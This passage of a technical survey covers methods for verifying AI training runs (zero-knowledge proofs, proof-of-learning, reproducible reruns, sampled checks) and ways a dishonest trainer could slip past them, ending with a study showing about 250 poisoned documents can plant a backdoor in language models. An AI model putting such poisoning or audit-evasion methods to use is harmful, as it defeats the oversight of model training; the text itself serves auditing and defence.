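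SUMMER has a second chain inside each training step. A recurrent network reads a text one character at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. It uses the same weights at every character to calculate the next state from the previous one. The proof must show that each calculation in the forward pass starts from the state the previous one produced, and that the backward pass adds up the gradients from every character. Otherwise, the server could use a false state at each character even if the weights were correct at the start and end of the step.

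Li and Fan use LogUp for softmax and for tanh, the function that keeps the hidden state between −1 and 1. They report in their 2026 revision that SUMMER is 8.5 times faster than a general-purpose recursive system and uses 11.6 times less memory. Proving a thousand steps would take about 19 hours. Like Kaizen, SUMMER proves that the updates were computed correctly from a committed dataset, but an auditor who wants all four claims also has to fix the schedule, seed and starting weights.

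### How VFT enforces a data schedule

Before training, VFT's trainer publishes three hashes, one each for the dataset, the starting model, and a manifest of the data sources, preprocessing, batch rules and training settings. Each leaf in the dataset's Merkle tree includes the record's source and licence.

The proof of step t contains a hash hₜ of the model before the step and a hash hₜ₊₁ of the model after it. The proof also covers AdamW's running averages. VFT merges these proofs in pairs until there is one proof per epoch, and then merges the epoch proofs. Akgül and colleagues call this folding, but it is recursion in the sense used here because each merge checks two complete proofs. Each epoch's proof shows that the hash after each step matches the hash before the next, and that the batches follow the manifest.

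What the proof guarantees about the data depends on the sampling mode. In public mode, the auditor computes each batch from a shared seed and checks that the trainer used those records. This enforces the schedule, but a trainer who picks the seed can still try many seeds.

In private mode, the trainer hides the record numbers and proves only that each record used is in the dataset and that the epoch stays within certain upper limits, such as a maximum number of medical texts. If the hospital's limit were eight records per epoch, a server could use patients 1 and 2 in all four steps and stay within it. Private mode therefore does not prove that the server read every record.

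VFT also gives a weaker guarantee that the server followed the stated algorithm. It accepts an update if each number is within a set tolerance of the exact result, to allow for rounding and approximations. A dishonest server could shift a weight by the full tolerance in the same direction at every step. One epoch over 200,000 examples takes 3,125 steps with batches of 64, so the shifts alone could add up to 3,125 times the tolerance.

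An auditor must also be able to verify that the released weights correspond to the last hash. Akgül and colleagues first define hₜ as a hash of the current weights and later as a hash of the previous hash and the latest update. The auditor can compute only the first from the released weights. An implementation that uses the second needs an additional proof that both hashes correspond to the same model.

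VFT's proving times also look surprisingly low, at less than half a second per text with batches of 64, while VeriLoRA takes 4.5 to 13.5 minutes for one text. Xia and colleagues list VFT's model size as not reported, so a direct comparison is impossible. The VFT paper's estimate of the resources needed includes the trained weights and the attention checks but leaves out the matrix products with the frozen weights, which a complete proof also has to cover.

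### Differentially private training

Some whole-run proofs concern a privacy promise. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the result of training. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, a training algorithm A must satisfy

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.55, no outcome can be more than about 1.73 times as likely with one dataset as with the other, apart from the small allowance δ.

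Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so it cannot be proved from the finished weights. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) therefore proposes verifying the training algorithm.

The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds noise. In the hospital's first step, the two gradients are (1, 2) and (−3, −4), with lengths 2.24 and 5. With a maximum of 2.5, the first stays the same and the second shrinks to (−1.5, −2). The server adds them to get (−0.5, 0), adds random noise to each number, and divides by two. Noise reduces accuracy, so a server that wants a better model has a reason to leave it out or to look for a seed that makes it small.

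The auditor cannot prevent this by supplying the seed openly, because anyone who knows the seed can compute the noise and subtract it. In *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the auditor and the server each contribute a random number to the seed, as in a coin flip by commitment, but the server never reveals its number. Instead, it proves that all the randomness in training came from the combined seed.

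Confidential-DPproof treats the whole run as one circuit. It shuffles the committed records with the seed, splits them into batches, and checks every gradient, every noise value and the exact number of steps. This enforces all four data claims for the committed records, but the proof grows with every step, and the auditor has to take part throughout.

In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 225 training steps took about 100 hours. The model reached 91% accuracy with ε = 0.55. Stopping after four hours gave 80% accuracy but a stronger privacy guarantee, ε = 0.18. The proof covers the training of a logistic regression, but not of the larger network that supplied its features. That network had been trained on public images using other researchers' methods.

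The certified ε has two further limits. The standard privacy calculation assumes that each record enters a batch independently at random, but the tested protocol shuffles the records and cuts them into batches of fixed size. Shamsabadi and colleagues expect that matching the calculation exactly would add very little overhead. The proof also does not cover changes made before the commitment. For example, a server could add the average stay of all eight patients to every record as an extra feature. Patient 2's stay would then affect eight gradients, and limiting the length of each gradient would no longer limit that patient's influence as the calculation assumes.

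*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) uses recursion to keep the final proof at 3 to 4 kB, which takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. Each recursive proof carries forward the dataset's digest and the commitment to the starting weights, so the server cannot change either during the run. According to Xia and colleagues, proving takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million weights. A step with 64 records would therefore take between 22 seconds and nine minutes to prove, but memory is the main limit.

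VeriDP enforces the starting weights, the training rule and membership in the committed dataset. Its published protocol uses the batch number to calculate the noise, but none of the listed checks determines which batch belongs to which step. The statement being proved would need to include a batch schedule to show that the server read every record and to justify a privacy calculation that assumes random batches.

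VeriDP's seed also needs an input the server doesn't control. The server makes the seed by combining a secret number it chooses with a hash of the step, the batch, the dataset's digest and the server's commitment to that number. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that this prevents the server from searching for a favourable seed. But the server can compute the hash itself, so it can still try many secret numbers before it publishes a commitment. They also suggest adding a public random value to the hash, which would stop the search if the value appeared only after the server had published its commitment.

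## Why proving full training costs too much

Among the systems that prove whole training runs and state their model's size, SUMMER handles the largest network, with 12 million weights. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. In principle, a server could prove its training step by step with the same methods. The proving overhead, which is the computation needed for the proof divided by the computation needed for the training, prevents this.

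### Where the overhead comes from

Graphics cards train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, using circuits called tensor cores that multiply whole blocks of these numbers at once. Proof systems based on elliptic curves need numbers of about 256 bits. The card has no instruction for multiplying numbers this long, so it splits each into eight 32-bit pieces and multiplies every piece of one by every piece of the other, which takes 64 small multiplications. Reducing the result modulo the proof system's prime takes about as many again.

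Nvidia's A100 data-centre card can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds per second on 16-bit numbers. Xia and colleagues measured a limit of about 1.9 × 10¹³ integer instructions per second on the same card, enough for roughly 1.5 × 10¹¹ field multiplications. A field multiplication therefore takes around a thousand times as much computing time as a multiplication in ordinary training. Sumcheck reduces this overhead because the server can prove a matrix product without repeating every multiplication in it. Newer systems also use fields of 31 to 64 bits, where a multiplication takes only a few instructions.

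The size of the witness is another problem. Ordinary training can discard most intermediate results soon after using them, but a proof has to account for every activation, gradient, remainder and lookup. The hospital's model has two weights, but the witness for its training step in whole numbers contains thirty numbers. Six describe the two patients, four are the old and new weights, and two are errors. The other eighteen are the predictions, gradients and updates before and after division, along with their remainders. At 256 bits each, the thirty numbers take up 960 bytes, while two 16-bit weights take up four bytes.

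Large models show a similar ratio. To prove one adapter fine-tuning step on a model with seven billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, one layer at a time, while the weights themselves need 14 GB.

The server must also commit to much of this data. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to 2²⁸ numbers (about 1.1 GB) and prove a value from them. At that speed, 2.9 TB would take two weeks. Graphics cards are faster, and the server doesn't have to commit to every temporary value, but the amount of data is still a burden because the server has to generate it, move it between memories, commit to it, and later load it again to open the commitments.

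Finally, the graphics card uses floating-point arithmetic, while the proof uses field arithmetic. Floating-point sums depend on the order of additions because each result is rounded to a fixed number of leading digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Field arithmetic is exact and gives the same sum in any order.

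A server can avoid the mismatch by training in whole numbers, as ZkAudit does for small classifiers. It is not yet known whether this preserves accuracy when training large models. Alternatively, the server can train in floating point and prove every rounding. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that this takes about 90 equations per multiply-add. Llama 3.1's training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiply-adds, so a complete proof of this kind would need about 1.7 × 10²⁷ equations. Standard sumcheck cannot reduce this number because it works on exact sums, but researchers have begun to develop a version for approximate ones.

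### Measurements of six provers

To find out which of these costs matters most in practice, Xia and colleagues ran six public provers: zkLLM, DeepProve, VeriLoRA, VeriDP, ZKTorch and Expander, a GKR prover that can switch between commitment schemes. The tasks were inference, adapter fine-tuning and small-scale private training, plus single network blocks for Expander and ZKTorch. They assigned each timed part of a proof to one of eight categories, such as generating the witness or opening commitments. Most results are medians of three runs after a warm-up, but a few of the longest configurations ran only once.

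The largest cost depends on the prover and on the length of the text. The table shows two of the categories.

| Prover and model | Length of text | Proving time | Opening commitments | Generating the witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, 7 billion weights | 64 tokens | 38.0 s | 46.7% | 3.6% |
| VeriLoRA, 7 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 26.1% | 16.0% |
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-weight model | 1,024 tokens | 33.6 s | 35.9% | about 32% |
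| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-weight model | 2,048 tokens | 47.8 s | 25.5% | 44.0% |

In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to the weights takes about 11.5 seconds at any text length, because the weights are the same. Opening the intermediate values takes 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds for 2,048. The witness grows even faster, probably because attention compares every token with every other. Lookups take between 27% and 39% of VeriLoRA's time at all lengths.

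The other provers divide their time differently. Expander spends 80–85% on sumcheck, and ZKTorch spends 56.3% on making commitments, so no single improvement would help all of them much. Even if opening commitments took no time, VeriLoRA's proof for 2,048 tokens would still take 187 seconds, down from 253.

Memory limited what the provers could run more than it slowed them down. Where the researchers could measure it, moving data took at most 8% of the time. But a fine-tuning step with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 GB, so it could not run on a 40 GB card. It finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB card. DeepProve's use of ordinary computer memory rose from 60 GB for 64 tokens to 260 GB for 1,024 tokens, for a model with only 270 million weights.

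Xia and colleagues also tested the seven basic operations, or kernels, on which provers spend most of their time:

- multi-scalar multiplication, which adds up many multiples of elliptic-curve points
- the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that converts polynomials between two forms
- sumcheck
- lookups
- hashing
- encoding data for hash-based commitments
- field multiplication

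On the A100, simple sumchecks were limited by the card's capacity for integer instructions, not by memory speed as earlier researchers had assumed. They used at most 59% of the memory bandwidth. Lookups used at most 5%, and lost time because parallel parts of the calculation had to wait for each other. Faster memory would therefore do little to speed up either.

### How much better engineering removed

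Better software might seem the obvious remedy, so Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's code, one after another, and timed the proof of one layer for 1,024 tokens:

- Keeping the prover running between stages, instead of restarting it, saved 2.3 seconds.
- Switching to Pippenger's method, a standard way of speeding up multi-scalar multiplication, added 1.3 seconds.
- Keeping whole numbers on the card while generating the witness added 2.2 seconds.
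- Keeping intermediate values on the card instead of writing them to disk saved 1.3 seconds.

Together, these changes reduced the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Pippenger's method has a fixed overhead, so it saves time only on large sums, and three of the six openings were small. The third change had saved 4.8 seconds on another server, perhaps because several jobs were competing for the disk there. The result covers one program and four changes, so it doesn't set a limit on what software can achieve, but it does show that an optimisation can fail to speed up a real prover, or even slow it down.

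### The overhead as a ratio

VeriLoRA reports that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Xia and colleagues measured ratios of 5,000 for 64 tokens and 11,100 for 2,048 tokens on the model with seven billion weights.

The higher of these implies that an ordinary step took 23 milliseconds. But the forward pass alone over 2,048 tokens needs about 2.9 × 10¹³ operations, which take an A100 at least 92 milliseconds. The ordinary step that was timed probably covered only part of the model, such as one layer. If the proof covered the whole model, a ratio of about a thousand is more plausible.

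Their ratio for zkLLM, by contrast, seems too low. They report that proving one layer for 2,048 tokens takes 249 times as long as the ordinary computation, which implies that the ordinary computation takes 0.19 seconds. That is about right for all 32 layers but far too long for one. They estimate that proving all 32 layers takes 25.5 minutes, which is about 8,000 times as long as 0.19 seconds.

These corrections are inferred from the published numbers. They suggest that provers of this generation have overheads in the thousands for large models, and that a thousand is near the low end.

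### Extrapolating to a full training run

Meta reports that Llama 3.1's largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100 cards, the successor to the A100. If each card does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is less than half its top speed, the run takes

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 67 days. At a thousandfold overhead, the proof would occupy the same cluster for about 184 years. Published estimates put the cost of the training run at $60–120 million, so the proof would cost $60–120 billion at the same prices. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate an overhead of 500,000, which would mean about 92,000 years.

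These are years of work for one cluster. The calendar time could be shorter because, as Sun and Zhang point out, a prover can handle different training steps at the same time. At a thousandfold overhead, a developer with a thousand such clusters could finish the proof in 67 days, but the developer would need more than 16 million H100s.

The extrapolation assumes that an overhead reported for adapters on models of up to 13 billion weights also applies to full training of a model about thirty times larger. With adapters, the server commits to the frozen weights once, while in full training every weight changes at every step, but this difference matters less than it might seem.

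zkLLM takes 986 seconds on an A100 to commit to 13 billion weights. At that speed, committing to 405 billion weights and the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each would take about 26 hours on one card, or less than six seconds on 16,384. An ordinary training step with a batch of 16 million tokens takes about six seconds too. The new commitments would therefore cost about as much as the training itself, which is little compared with a thousandfold overhead.

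Other differences could make the true figure worse. A model of this size doesn't fit on one card, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no existing prover accounts for training spread over a large cluster. The extrapolation also leaves out the computation needed to merge the step proofs.

There are no measurements of proving full training at anything near this size. Kaizen takes 22 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training the same kind of network and rerunning the training as a check takes 6 seconds per step. Kaizen therefore takes 220 times as long, and more than 220 times as long as ordinary training, because the 6 seconds include the check.

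### The source of the 500,000 figure

The estimate by Baker and colleagues is a rough calculation about inference, given in a footnote. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as an overhead for training, however, and describe their own proposal as needing roughly five orders of magnitude less computation.

The calculation starts from the 803 seconds that zkLLM takes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights on an A100. In a separate benchmark, the same model on the same type of card generated 668 tokens per second without a proof. Baker and colleagues count each proof as one token, which gives

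803 × 668 ≈ 536,000,

or roughly 500,000. But zkLLM's proof covers a text of 2,048 tokens. Dividing by 2,048 reduces the overhead to about 260.

An overhead of 260 is probably too low, because generating tokens one after another is slower than processing a finished text in one pass. An A100 running at half its top speed would process the 2,048 tokens in one pass in about a third of a second, which puts zkLLM's overhead at about 2,400.

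The half-million figure makes sense only for a server that proves every generated token separately. Training processes whole texts, so neither that figure nor the 92,000-year estimate applies to it. The 184-year estimate is much better supported, though the true figure could easily be several times higher.

### Hashing the dataset is a small part of the bill

For small models, binding the data can take more work than proving the computation, as it did in Pantry's test with patient records. For a large model, proving the computation takes more work, because the computation needed to train on a token grows with the number of weights, while the computation needed to hash it doesn't.

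Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 405 billion weights needs about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token, or 1.2 × 10¹² multiply-adds. At four bytes per token, the estimates for the larger hospital's 1 GB dataset imply that rebuilding the hash tree takes about 1,900 equations per token with SHA-256, or about 34 with Poseidon. Even if sumcheck reduced the work for the multiply-adds by a factor of ten thousand, 120 million operations per token would remain.

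Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly expect that, in their own design, the Merkle paths that tie sampled values to earlier commitments will take less than 0.1% of the proving budget, and the multiply-adds more than 99%. A developer therefore saves almost no proving work by leaving the data owner's digest out of the statement.

### Smaller fields, tensor cores and special chips

The newest inference provers have much lower overheads. Solberg's system and FlashProve have overheads of 41 to 95. Solberg's system uses a small field and 8-bit products, which avoids much of the computation that long numbers require. Xia and colleagues list a prover from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the card could process about 6,500 tokens per second without a proof, so the overhead is around 120.

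If training provers matched the 41- to 95-fold overhead of the best inference provers, proving the Llama run would occupy its cluster for about 8 to 17 years and cost roughly $2.5–11 billion. That overhead would be harder to reach for training than for inference, because the server also has to prove the gradients and updates, and training may need more than 8-bit precision.

Better hardware could reduce the time further. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty accelerator designs, whose developers report the following gains, among others:

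| Design | Hardware | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| TensorZKP | Tensor cores in graphics cards | 955 times over a processor, 36 times over ordinary graphics-card code |
| Chimera | Graphics card and processor | 8 times for sumcheck, 1.3 to 1.6 times for the whole proof |
| Hirner and colleagues | Reprogrammable chip | Up to 65 times for proving a commitment, 3.9 times for a whole proof |
| UniZK | Custom chip | 97 times over a processor, 46 times over a graphics card |
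| zkPHIRE | Custom chip | 1,486 times over a processor, 12 times over the best earlier chip of the same area |
| MORPH | Google's TPU, an existing AI chip | Up to 10 times for the number-theoretic transform, none for multi-scalar multiplication |

VeriLoRA already runs on a graphics card, so its overhead should be divided only by speedups measured against graphics cards, not CPUs. Even if UniZK's 46-fold speedup over graphics cards applied to every part of a training proof, a thousandfold overhead would fall only to about 22-fold, and the proof would still take the cluster four years.

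The speedup is unlikely to apply to every part of the proof. When Chimera makes sumcheck eight times faster, polynomial commitments become the bottleneck, so the whole proof speeds up by much less. Nine of the twenty designs focus on multi-scalar multiplication or the number-theoretic transform, while large-model provers rely mainly on sumcheck and lookups. None of the designs focuses on lookups, and only one speeds up witness generation. Three were tested on neural networks, all of them image classifiers.

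Custom chips also take years to develop, and proof systems have changed quickly. Within a few years, researchers have moved from 256-bit fields to much smaller ones, and from elliptic curves toward hashes. A chip designed for today's methods could be out of date before it ships. Xia and colleagues therefore see more promise in programmable designs and in the AI chips that providers already own.

Better recursion would help little, because the server still has to prove every step. The 184-year extrapolation already leaves out the time spent merging proofs, so faster merging would not shorten it.

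### Whether the gap can close

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that any of this will be enough. A developer that spends $100 million on training might accept a proof that costs a few million, but not one that costs several billion. Even Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who are optimists, aim for an overhead below 10% during training. Cutting a thousandfold overhead to 10% requires a 10,000-fold reduction, and starting from the overhead of the best inference provers would still require a 400- to 950-fold reduction.

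Balan and colleagues judged in 2025 that proofs of training had become feasible for useful but limited models. Baker and colleagues also object that the systems they reviewed expose the model's architecture, which is often a trade secret. *VeriLoRA* (2025) is more hopeful about practical use, but it still lists proof systems with lower hardware requirements and shorter proving times as future work.

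Rapid recent progress gives some reason for optimism. Solberg's system, which came two years after zkLLM, needs about a ninth of zkLLM's proving time for twice as many tokens and a model more than twice as large. The two ran on different hardware and zkLLM also hides the weights, so the comparison favors the newer system. Even so, much of the earlier overhead evidently came from particular designs. Xia and colleagues expect further reductions in overhead from number formats that suit both training and proofs. If a model were trained in such a format, the tensor cores could produce most of the witness during ordinary training.

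Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue against proving every calculation. They propose that the developer publish hashes of intermediate results during training and later prove only a random sample of the calculations. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training at Llama's scale, mostly because the cards would have to perform floating-point operations in a fixed order. The proofs themselves would add a fraction of a percent. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about three years of June 2026, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

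The paper's figures are estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet, and it lists thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights. zkDL and Kaizen have passed that size in whole-number arithmetic, but this design needs floating point, and the paper acknowledges that a fundamental obstacle there would require rethinking the protocol. The low overhead also depends on checking only a sample, so the design doesn't reduce the computation needed to prove every step.

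## Cheaper checks and what they give up

If proving every operation is impractical, a developer can still give an auditor some evidence. One option is the sampled proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. An auditor can also rerun the training, test the finished model, or rely on a chip that signs a statement of what it ran. Most of these checks still use the data owner's digest, and some would add only a few percent of overhead to training. But the auditor may have to see the data, trust someone else, or accept that small changes go unnoticed.

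### Rerunning parts of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. The server saves the model's weights at regular intervals as checkpoints. The auditor picks a few intervals, reruns the training steps in them on the same records, and compares each result with the next checkpoint.

On ordinary hardware, the reported result and the auditor's rerun rarely match exactly, so the auditor has to accept small differences. One measure divides the distance between the two results by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. Suppose the hospital's server reports that the weights went from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), and the auditor's rerun ends at (1.1, 1.11). The results are 0.01 apart and the weights moved by about 0.145 on average, so the difference is about 7%. An auditor with a tolerance of 5% would reject the interval.

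Proof-of-learning was a tool for ownership disputes, in which a thief would have to do as much work to fake a training log as the real trainer did to produce one. It only has to resist cheaters who do less work than the original training required. A server that wants to hide which records it used may be willing to do more.

Later researchers fooled the scheme in two ways. Some constructed artificial data that lead from one chosen checkpoint to the next, so the rerun succeeds. Others falsified a modest share of the intervals, which an auditor who reruns only a few will probably miss.

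Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapt the method to check which data the server used, and call the result proof of training data. The auditor receives the dataset, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor runs three tests that need little computation on every interval, and reruns only the intervals that look suspicious.

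The first test concerns the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the records. To compute it, the server hashes every record, joins the hashes to a number it chooses, and hashes the result. If the server replaced the hospital's first two patients with the invented pair from the forged training step, the seed would change, and the forgery would no longer lead to the same model. But the server's number has 32 bits, so a server with enough computing power for several runs can still try different numbers and choose among the resulting models.

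The second test uses a side effect of training. Just after training on a text, a language model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For each batch of claimed data, the auditor measures this advantage at several checkpoints. If the log is accurate, the advantage should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that batch.

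The auditor can use the same measurement to calculate an upper limit on how much data the server skipped. Suppose the auditor measures the jump for many unseen texts and marks the range containing the lowest 10% of results. Suppose also that 6% of the texts the server claims to have used in an interval fall in that range. Skipped texts behave like unseen ones, so if the server skipped a share s of the claimed texts, at least s × 10% of the claimed texts would fall in the range. Since only 6% do, the server skipped at most 60%. An honest server should get a much lower limit, because few texts that the model has just been trained on have a jump that small.

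The third test looks at how far the weights moved in each interval, because extra training data usually moves them further.

Choi and colleagues tried these checks on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Using only 1% of the texts, the auditor could tell whether the server had skipped 5% of the data in an interval. The checks also caught a server that joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, which is how the other hospital's weights (4, −1) entered the three-step run. The weights jump at the join, and the model after it shows no sign of having memorised the earlier data. A server can hide the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but these fail the memorisation test.

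Added data is harder to find, because the auditor cannot test for texts it doesn't know about. Adding 50% more web text to an interval, or 5% more text of a different kind (computer code), moved the weights noticeably further. A smaller addition in a few intervals would pass the check. Choi and colleagues say this is why their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

With 1% of the texts, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, plus the compute for any reruns. That is a small amount for evidence that the server read most of the committed records in the scheduled order. But the evidence is statistical, and the auditor has to see the data and the weights. The memorisation effect also weakens near the end of training, and nobody has shown that it holds for every kind of model. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the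 model produces its own training data during the run, so nobody can commit to the data in advance.

### Repeating the whole run

An auditor with enough computing power can repeat the training and compare the results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, describes a procedure for settling disputes this way. The procedure is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless someone challenges it.

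Suppose the hospital's server saves a hash of the weights after every fifth step. The forty steps give eight hashes, c1 to c8, and the server builds a Merkle tree over them. If the hospital becomes suspicious, it asks an auditor to run the same forty steps and build a second tree. If the roots match, the server trained correctly. If the server cheated in step 23, the search goes as follows:

1. The roots differ, so the two parties compare the left halves of their trees. The hashes for c1 to c4 match, which means they agree up to step 20.
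2. In the right half, the hashes for c5 and c6 together differ.
3. The hashes for c5 alone differ, so the dispute concerns steps 21 to 25.

A judge can now take the weights after step 20, which both sides accept, and rerun only five steps. With a large dataset, the judge would need only the records used in those steps, with membership proofs against the hospital's digest. With a million checkpoints, the search for the disputed steps would take twenty comparisons. A server that refuses to reveal a hash loses the dispute.

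The search works only if two honest runs give exactly the same weights. Otherwise the trees would already differ at the first checkpoint, and the auditor would accuse every honest server. Rounding errors differ between types of graphics card, so Srivastava and colleagues have both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits or less. This removes most of the differences, because the errors start in the last digits.

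Rounding fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, the server might compute 1.2499999 and round it to 1.2, while the auditor computes 1.2500001 and rounds it to 1.3. To prevent this, the server records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But copying every decision would cause other mismatches. If the server rounds 1.1999999 up to 1.2, an auditor with 1.2000001 who also rounded up would get 1.3. The server therefore records a direction only for values close to a boundary and marks all others "ignore".

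With these logs, training an image classifier with 23 million weights and GPT-2 with 117 million gave identical weights on every pairing of three types of Nvidia card. With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the server and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The logs are large. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte (3⁵ = 243), and compression saves a little more. The classifier still needed 91 MB per step, or about 7 TB over its hundred epochs. GPT-2 needed 18 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for a proof-of-learning log that saves the weights at every step. Almost all of this storage is wasted, since the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step. *Verde* (2025) instead settles such disputes with a library of reproducible GPU operations, which it tests with 32-bit numbers on four Nvidia cards.

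A dishonest server could choose the rounding directions to suit itself, so with n borderline values it could pick among 2ⁿ models. This resembles trying many seeds, because each model still comes from the right records and settings. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a server could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

An auditor who repeats the training run with an agreed seed and starting weights can be as sure of all four data claims as with a full proof. A single invented patient normally changes the weights, and therefore the root. Repeating the run for a model like Llama 3.1 would cost at least another $60–120 million, still far less than a full proof. The auditor also has to see the records and the weights. Anyone who relies on the verdict must trust that at least one of the auditors is honest, and a patient cannot check the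 verdict later from a file.

### Proving a random sample

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the data and model private and avoids a second run. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the dataset's Merkle root, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The auditor then picks some records at random, and the developer proves one complete training step on them. This shows that the committed procedure runs on the real machines.

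During training, the graphics cards hash six tables of intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain. The auditor later names a step, a table and some random positions in it. The developer reruns that part and proves that the values match the published roots and that each follows from the previous ones by the committed procedure. The auditor chooses a secret seed for these challenges in advance and reveals it only after the chain is final, so the developer cannot know beforehand which steps will be checked.

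Published roots alone would not be enough, because a developer could train one model and publish a consistent set of roots for a computation that was not part of that training. The design therefore includes a device on the network cables between the machines, which hashes the messages passing through. A challenged value that crossed the network has to match both the developer's root and the device's. Counting the messages also reveals extra training steps. The device cannot hash traffic between cards inside one machine, and no open design fast enough for such a network exists yet.

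The paper's estimate of 2–10% training overhead is based on one set of measurements. On a single machine with eight H100 cards, forcing a model with seven billion weights to calculate in a fixed order slowed training by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% for texts of 8,192. The hashing overhead is an estimate, and so is the extrapolation from eight cards to thousands. The total leaves out one common way of splitting a layer across several cards, which in tests ran in a fixed order only with settings that lost 64–89% of the bandwidth between cards. The three-year forecast for a prototype assumes coordinated progress on several open problems.

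### What a sample misses

If a fraction f of the steps is false and the auditor checks k steps at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With 300 checks and 1% of the steps false, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of steps that are false | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
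| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | about 3 million |

The formula allows the auditor to pick the same step twice. Even without repeats, an auditor has to check 950,000 steps of a million-step run to have a 95% chance of finding the only false one. Sampling that many steps saves almost no work compared with a full proof.

Sampling is good at finding large amounts of undeclared data. Suppose a developer trains on twice as much data as it committed to, so that half the batches contain uncommitted records. Seven random checks of the batches will find this more than 99% of the time. If the developer adds only 10% more data, the auditor needs 49 checks to reach the same probability.

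A single false step can do a lot of damage, though. In one step, the hospital's server could replace its weights with the other hospital's (4, −1) and then continue honestly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that sampling catches a single bad step with a probability of only about k/T, where T is the number of steps. The weight-change test from proof of training data would probably reveal this, but in this design the auditor does not see the weights, so the developer would have to prove that no step changed them too much.

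The budget also limits what a sample can detect. For a model of Llama's size, checking one matrix product costs about $12 and checking a complete step about $14,000. The paper suggests spending $326,000 on a run of 100,000 steps, which would pay for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers, and checks of ten complete steps. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten complete checks would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The cheaper checks would fall on about a hundred false steps, but each would detect only an error in the operations it covers. With a thousand complete checks, the chance of missing every false step falls to about 0.004%, but the cost rises to as much as $14 million, or 14% of a $100 million training budget.

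Even a complete check looks at only a sample of each matrix product. If it samples 4,605 random entries, it has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing a change to 1% of the entries, but a more than 99% chance of missing a change to one entry in a million. Hardware faults can also help hide cheating. The paper estimates that a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 accidental bit errors, and nobody yet has a reliable test to tell them from small deliberate changes.

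### A few hundred documents can be enough

Whether these gaps matter depends on how much a small change can achieve. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with a working backdoor produces gibberish when the trigger appears in a prompt and writes normally otherwise.

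They trained 72 models in all. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. When they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different kind of backdoor, which switched the model from English to German.

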